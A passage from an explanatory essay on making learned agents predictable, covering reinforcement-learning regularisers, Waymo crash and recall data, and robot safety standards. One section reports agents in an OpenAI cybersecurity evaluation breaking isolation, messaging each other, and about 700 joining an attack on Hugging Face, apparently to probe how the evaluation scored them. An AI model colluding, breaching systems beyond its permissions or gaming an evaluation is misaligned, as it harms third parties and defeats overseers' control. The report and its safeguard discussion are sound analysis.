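| Spread out over several landmarks | 159 | 183 | 216 |
| Bounce a ball off a spring that joins two agents | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Chase a prey | 834 | 946 | 917 |
| Reach separate landmarks while tied together | 18.1 | 12.9 | 8.8 |

Only the first and last differences between TeamReg and MADDPG are clear. Roy and colleagues also call the improvement in the ball task significant, but the standard errors are 1.6 and 1.3, so the difference of 1.8 could easily be due to chance. In a simulated football game, both TeamReg teams and ordinary teams hardly ever scored.

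TeamReg halved the reward in the last task, the only one with an adversarial component. Each agent in that task tries to pull the other towards its own landmark, so becoming predictable may not help it. In the first task, by contrast, an agent benefits from knowing which landmark its teammates will take.

Prediction errors were lower with TeamReg than with the λ₁ term alone, so the agents became easier for their teammates to predict. The errors were also small at the very start of training, when the agents barely moved. An agent that does very little is easy to predict, so a large λ₂ could encourage inactivity.

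TeamReg does not require a list of goals or a model of how people reason. But the only observers were teammates trained alongside the agent. They could predict an arbitrary convention as easily as a sensible one, so the results do not show that a new partner, human or otherwise, would find the agent predictable.

### Penalising irregular behaviour

An agent can also become more predictable by varying its behaviour less. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, subtract a penalty for the *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty about the next state given the current one. If μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, and P(s′ | s) is the probability that it moves to s′ next, the entropy rate in bits is

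H = −Σ_s μ(s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) log₂ P(s′ | s)

and the agent maximises J − kH, where J is its expected reward and k sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a patrol robot reaches a junction on every fifth step and otherwise has only one way to go. Its entropy rate is 1/5 of a bit per step if it chooses left or right with equal probability, and zero if it always goes left. If always going left reduces its average reward by 0.1 per step, a robot trained to maximize average reward minus k times the entropy rate will always go left once k exceeds 0.5.

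The penalty applies to randomness in the environment as well as in the policy, so an agent may avoid a crowded corridor because it is hard to predict where the crowd will push it. A large penalty can make the agent stand still if doing so loses little reward.

A low entropy rate helps an observer who has already learned the agent's routine, but it may not help anyone infer the agent's goal. For instance, suppose a robot always walks to a point midway between two doors before turning towards one of them. Its entropy rate is zero once we know which door it is heading for, but a new observer learns the goal only when the robot turns. A more legible robot would drift towards the correct door from the start, but the penalty does not encourage this.

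The penalty can also be dangerous when the agent faces an opponent. In the two-site game, the equilibrium strategy has an entropy of about 0.92 bits per attack, while always attacking B has zero entropy. A large enough penalty would therefore make the attacker fully predictable.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues report policies that are near-optimal and more predictable in tasks modelled on human–robot interaction. A designer can calculate the entropy rate without any observer, so a low value does not by itself show that people found the agent easier to anticipate.

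### Staying close to human play

People already have expectations about how other people act, so an agent can become less surprising by imitating them. Pure imitation also copies their mistakes. A compromise is to maximise reward while penalising departures from a model of human behaviour. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) use this objective in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, and call their algorithm for simultaneous-move games piKL:

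E[u(a)] − λ D_KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(a) is the value of action a, π is the agent's policy and τ is a policy learned from human games. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B is worth 1 point more. With λ = 10, the agent chooses B about 11% of the time, almost as rarely as people do, and scores about 0.89 points less on average than if it always chose B. With λ = 1, it chooses B about 23% of the time and scores about 0.77 points less. With λ = 0.2, it chooses B about 94% of the time and scores about 0.06 points less.

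The formula also determines how good a surprising move has to be for the agent to play it. Suppose people would play a move once in 10,000 times, as Google estimated for AlphaGo's move 37. For the agent to be as likely to play it as a move that people nearly always play, it must be worth about 9.2λ more. A large λ would therefore rule out most moves like move 37, even very good ones.

Jacob and colleagues found that search with this kind of penalty predicted human moves in chess and Go more accurately than imitation alone, and played better. They then applied piKL to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's support. In the version without negotiation, piKL predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played substantially better.

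Human data matters more in Diplomacy than in chess because Diplomacy has several incompatible ways of playing well. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues reported in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) that an agent trained without human data learned a strategy incompatible with those of agents trained on human games. Other-Play addresses the same problem in Hanabi, but in Diplomacy the solution is to adopt the conventions people already use.

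Agents trained to stay close to human play have also done well against people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) describes a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Two versions of its agent, Diplodocus, had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero, which added negotiation in natural language, ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in an online league. These results show that an agent can stay close to human play and still win, but they do not measure how well the other players could predict its moves, which would require asking them for forecasts.

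The Maia chess programs are designed only to predict human moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions, each on games between players of similar strength. Maia predicted about 46% to 52% of human moves, depending on the version and the players, and each version was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on. A conventional engine predicts human moves less accurately because it looks for the best move. Maia can supply the human model τ, but the model is rough because it mispredicts about half of individual moves.

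An agent may also need to allow for a partner who would not find its best continuation. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies versions of chess in which a strong engine and a weaker one share a side. In one version, chance decides which of them makes each move. A standard engine can start a line that works only if the next move is exactly right, and its weaker partner may have to find that move. The paper's engines, trained to account for such partners, did better in the shared games than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess.

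The loss in task reward therefore depends on which task the designer has in mind. The compatible engines play worse alone but better when they share the board with a weaker partner. However, those partners were programs, and the engines succeeded by allowing for their mistakes. The engines' objective does not require the partner to understand why the stronger engine chose its move.

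## Safety when learned agents act near people

On a road or a factory floor, people can be injured if they wrongly predict what a learned agent will do, so they need time to change course when a prediction turns out wrong. A driver who misreads the car in front may hit it, whereas a Hanabi player who misreads a partner loses a few points.

### From a wrong forecast to a collision

A person near a learned agent expects it to take a certain action and commits to a response, such as following at a given distance, stepping off a kerb or reaching across a workbench. If the agent does something else, the person has to notice, choose a new response and carry it out. They collide if this takes longer than the time left.

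Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with another car 15 m behind it at the same speed. The self-driving car brakes hard, at 6 m/s², for something the driver behind cannot see. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide about 2.4 seconds after the self-driving car began braking, with the rear car still moving 9 m/s faster.

| Front car's braking | Rear driver's reaction time | Distance before rear car brakes | Result |
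|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s², unexpected | 1.5 s | 22.5 m | Collision at a speed difference of 9 m/s |
| 6 m/s², expected | 0.5 s | 7.5 m | Rear car stops 7.5 m short |
| 3 m/s², unexpected | 1.5 s | 22.5 m | Rear car stops about 11 m short |

In all three cases the rear driver brakes at 6 m/s² after reacting. The first two differ only by one second of anticipation, which a driver might gain by seeing a red light or a queue ahead. A gap of 22.5 m would also have prevented the collision, and a driver who didn't leave one may well be legally at fault. But people learn how much room to leave partly by seeing when other cars brake, and most of those cars have human drivers.

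Someone repairing a freeway behind a row of cones relies heavily on cars staying out of the work area, because they may have their back to the traffic and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 60 m in two seconds.

### What the crash figures compare

The most extensive crash data on driverless cars come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and the company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities.

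| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human figures come from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles. Waymo adjusts them to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. It also corrects the all-injury figure for underreporting, assuming that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. The first row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 implied by the benchmark. With so few crashes, the exact percentage is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

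This is the company's own analysis, but it uses public data that other researchers can check. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that 45% of Waymo's reported crashes involved no passengers, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which may explain some of the difference, but not the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, concludes "We Don't Know".

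Crash rates are more useful than raw counts. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes on California's dashboard for autonomous vehicles by 19 November 2026, but gives no mileage for Waymo or anyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

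Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, so its results do not show how the company's cars behave there. A low crash rate also does not show that a car is legible, because other people may prevent crashes by braking, waiting or stepping back, as the human players in Overcooked did when their partners would not give way. A car with fast sensors and brakes can also avoid most collisions while still baffling the people around it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes a passenger who thought he and his fiancée would die when their car sped up among construction signs and police lights. An injury rate would not capture this incident, because nobody was hurt.

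These figures also omit close calls. SFist (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found driverless cars were creating new problems for emergency services and city agencies, and were having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

### Rear-end crashes and hard braking

If a car often stopped unexpectedly, the effect should appear in front-to-rear crashes, where one vehicle runs into the back of another. Among the main types of injury crash, Waymo's improvement over the benchmark is smallest for this type. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, against 169 for the benchmark, a reduction of 48%. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against 404, a reduction of 96%. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's.

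Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety reports a much higher share, with rear-end impacts making up about 80% of Waymo's crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers nationally. These figures are hard to compare because Waymo has to report even minor contact, while most human data cover only crashes reported to the police. A high share can also result from preventing other kinds of crashes. If a fleet eliminated every crash at intersections and nothing else changed, its share of rear-end crashes would rise without any increase in their number.

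Waymo's categories also don't separate crashes where its car hit another vehicle from those where another vehicle hit its car. Even a car hit from behind may have been waiting at a red light, which is very predictable behavior. To find out how many of these crashes followed a surprising stop, researchers would need the speed and braking of both vehicles in the seconds beforehand, and the same data for human drivers.

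Injury reports from people employed to sit in test vehicles are more direct evidence of surprising stops. At least 24 of them reported injuries from sudden braking and swerving in vehicles from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The figures come from workplace injury records that the news site TechCrunch obtained.

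BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* states that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Zoox's drivers described abrupt stops for nonexistent road debris.

Both companies answered that their test fleets had covered millions of miles, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary. The records show that trained people who were watching the road and knew the vehicle might brake could not always brace in time. The records have no comparison group, so they can't be used to determine whether these jobs are more dangerous than other driving jobs.

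### Closed lanes, traffic breaks and hand signals

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in every other market the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

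The DMV cited two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to hold it back.

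Waymo had already tried once to stop its cars from entering freeway construction zones. In its report to the federal safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo lists 13 such entries. Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

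*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. On 19 November, it filed a new recall that appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a permanent remedy, so it was keeping the cars off all freeways for now.

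Waymo filed a second recall that day for intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then lost sight of them. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account, though it is second-hand. It reports that on 8 May the car stopped as the officer directed, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. The car moved into an intersection that looked clear and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

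An earlier recall is the clearest case of a car misjudging another driver's intentions. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing lights but set off again too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and had replaced the software by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after the fix.

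These cases combine several kinds of failure in different proportions.

| Case | Perception | Rule or priority | What others probably expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise the closure signs | Entered a closed road | Workers expected no traffic |
| Bay Area closures, May 2026 | May not have recognised the zone | May have ranked other hazards above staying out | Workers expected no traffic |
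| Route 101, November 2026 | Cause not public | Entered a closed road | Workers expected no traffic |
| Interstate 280, November 2026 | Cause not public | Tried to pass a police block | Officers expected cars to stay behind |
| Hand-directed intersection, May 2026 | Saw the officer, then lost sight of them | Moved without a new signal | The officer expected the car to wait |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Stopped for the bus but misjudged whether it was in the way | Ranked making way above staying stopped | The bus driver and children expected it to wait |

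The last column is inferred from what people were doing, since nobody asked them for a forecast. For the police block, Hogan describes one driver's experience, his own, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. In a *traffic break*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan was confused the first time he saw one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the car. The manoeuvre relies on drivers doing this without having learned a specific rule.

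Distinguishing the failures matters because they need different repairs. Better sensors would not have kept the cars stopped for the school bus, because the cars had already detected it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another failure that better sensors would not have fixed, in which a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane it could not safely cross and slow down without stopping.

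These problems also shouldn't all be blamed on learned policies. A robotaxi combines learned components with maps, engineered rules and remote staff, and the recall reports don't identify which components were learned. Waymo's June remedy included both new software and operational changes, such as better advance information about planned construction. The cases are good evidence of what happens when a complicated machine acts against people's expectations, but only weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

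### Robots in shared workspaces

Designers can measure in advance the space an industrial robot arm will move through, so they can more easily limit the harm it can do. People still adjust their behaviour to what they expect the arm to do, as they did in the tea-order study.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration* (2015), Lasota and Shah had twenty people work at a table with a robot arm that either took its usual paths or avoided the area it predicted the person would reach into. When the arm avoided that area, people finished 5.57% sooner, stayed 15.1% further from the robot on average, and felt safer and more comfortable. The experiment does not show whether this was because the robot was easier to anticipate or because it was in the way less often.

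ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, does not rely on people predicting what the robot will do. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers the whole installation, including tools and layout. The 2025 revision added the requirements for people and robots sharing a space, which were previously in a separate technical specification. It also uses the term "collaborative applications" rather than "collaborative robots", because even a robot arm that moves gently is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

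Designers begin with a risk assessment and then choose among several protective measures. A person may guide the robot by hand, using controls that stop it when the person lets go. The robot may limit its force and pressure so that contact does not injure anyone. Or it may monitor its distance from people and slow down or stop when they come too close.

The required distance in the last case is, in simplified form,

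distance = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + margin

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the time the system takes to react, t_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and d_s is how far it travels while stopping. The margin allows for sensor errors and for the reach of an arm.

If a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop, the person covers 0.64 m and the robot about 0.25 m before the robot stops. Adding a margin of 0.2 m brings the required separation to about 1.1 m. This distance depends on the person's speed, but not on where the robot was going or why. Someone running at 3 m/s would need about 0.56 m more.

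A robot can satisfy these limits and still startle the people beside it. The standard also covers only industrial robots, so it does not apply to a delivery robot in a public corridor.

### Many software agents at once

Software agents can act on other people's computers faster than an overseer can follow. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

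At ten seconds per item, a person would need more than 190 hours to go through the record, so METR had to work backwards from what the agents had done, written and sent to each other. It concluded that the attack seemed to come mainly from an effort to understand how the evaluation scored its participants, rather than to steal the answers.

Someone who saw only the break-in could not have told these aims apart, as with the CoinRun agent in its training levels. The difference matters for prevention because locking away the answers would not remove an interest in the scoring. About 500 agents did not join, so any single aim attributed to the whole group describes only part of it.

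METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. An explanation that late can improve the next evaluation, but an overseer who wants to intervene has to recognise the agents' aim while they are still acting. The failed isolation was a more basic problem, because any forecast that treated the agents as independent would have been wrong once they began to communicate.

### Safeguards that do not need a full forecast

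The simplest way to limit the damage a policy can do is to restrict where and how fast it acts. At a given braking strength, a car needs four times as much distance to stop from 30 m/s as from 15 m/s, so slowing down helps even when the car has detected only a possible construction zone. Keeping cars off freeways, as Waymo did in November, removes the danger from them there but also ends freeway service.

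A *runtime check* is a program, simpler than the policy, that tests each proposed action against a few conditions before the agent carries it out. If an action fails, a safe fallback replaces it. For the intersection with the officer, one condition could be that a car stopped by a hand signal stays put until it sees a new signal or a remote operator releases it. Engineers can test this rule thoroughly without understanding the network that proposes the actions, but the rule works only if the car has recognised the signal.

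The same approach suits software agents. A check can block any action outside the agent's permissions, whatever the agent's reasons, and require a person's approval for irreversible actions. It should also test the conditions the other safeguards depend on, such as whether agents that are supposed to be separate still are.

Explicit signals help people predict what an agent will do. A brake light shows the driver behind that the car is slowing, though only once it has begun to slow. Land Line reports that the US trucking regulator has allowed driverless trucks to use warning beacons on their cabs when they stop on the shoulder. People can understand such signals without inferring anything from the vehicle's motion, provided they know what the signals mean and the vehicle does what it has signalled.

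Every safety calculation also assumes something about other people. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model for automated driving should consider, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake. It does not fix the values. A well-known model of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. If the rear car does not speed up while it reacts, the model's minimum gap is

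d = v_r ρ + v_r² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, b_r is the braking it can be sure of, and b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

With both cars at 15 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, b_r at 5 m/s² and b_f at 8 m/s², the required gap is 7.5 + 22.5 − 14.1, or about 15.9 m. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s², the required gap rises to about 18.8 m. Because the braking assumption is written down, investigators can check after a crash whether the front car braked harder than assumed or the rear car failed to keep its distance. However, the formula only sets how far an automated car stays behind others, so a person driving behind the automated car may still follow too closely.

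### When caution is the surprise

One objection to all these safeguards is that a cautious action can itself be unexpected. The hard stop that led to a collision at a speed difference of 9 m/s would have counted as cautious in a program that considered only the road ahead. A fallback can cause the same problem. BGR describes test vehicles that stopped suddenly because the whole autonomous system shut down in response to an internal fault.

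Two of Waymo's recalls suggest that the objection applies to more than braking, because in both a precaution against one problem may have led the cars into a worse one. In the May cases, the cars that entered construction zones may have been giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards. In the school-bus cases, a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses made them drive off.

Stopping a robot arm in a workshop usually leaves people safer, because there is no fast traffic behind it. This is why workplace standards can rely so heavily on stopping. But a car that stops in a live freeway lane becomes a hazard that other drivers have little reason to expect.

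A car that detects a possible obstacle can often brake early and gently instead of choosing between a sudden stop and no response. Suppose a car at 15 m/s detects something 60 m ahead that may be a rock or a plastic bag. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for one second while its sensors collect more evidence, it travels 14 m and slows to 13 m/s. It then has 46 m left and can stop in about 28 m at a moderate 3 m/s². The driver behind also gets a second's warning from the brake lights. If the object turns out to be a bag, the car has lost only 2 m/s of speed.

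This doesn't work if the object first appears 20 m ahead, because stopping takes almost 19 m even when braking at 6 m/s². The car has to brake hard immediately, and a program that braked more gently to avoid surprising the driver behind might hit a child. The people in the car behind then depend for their safety mostly on the gap their driver left.
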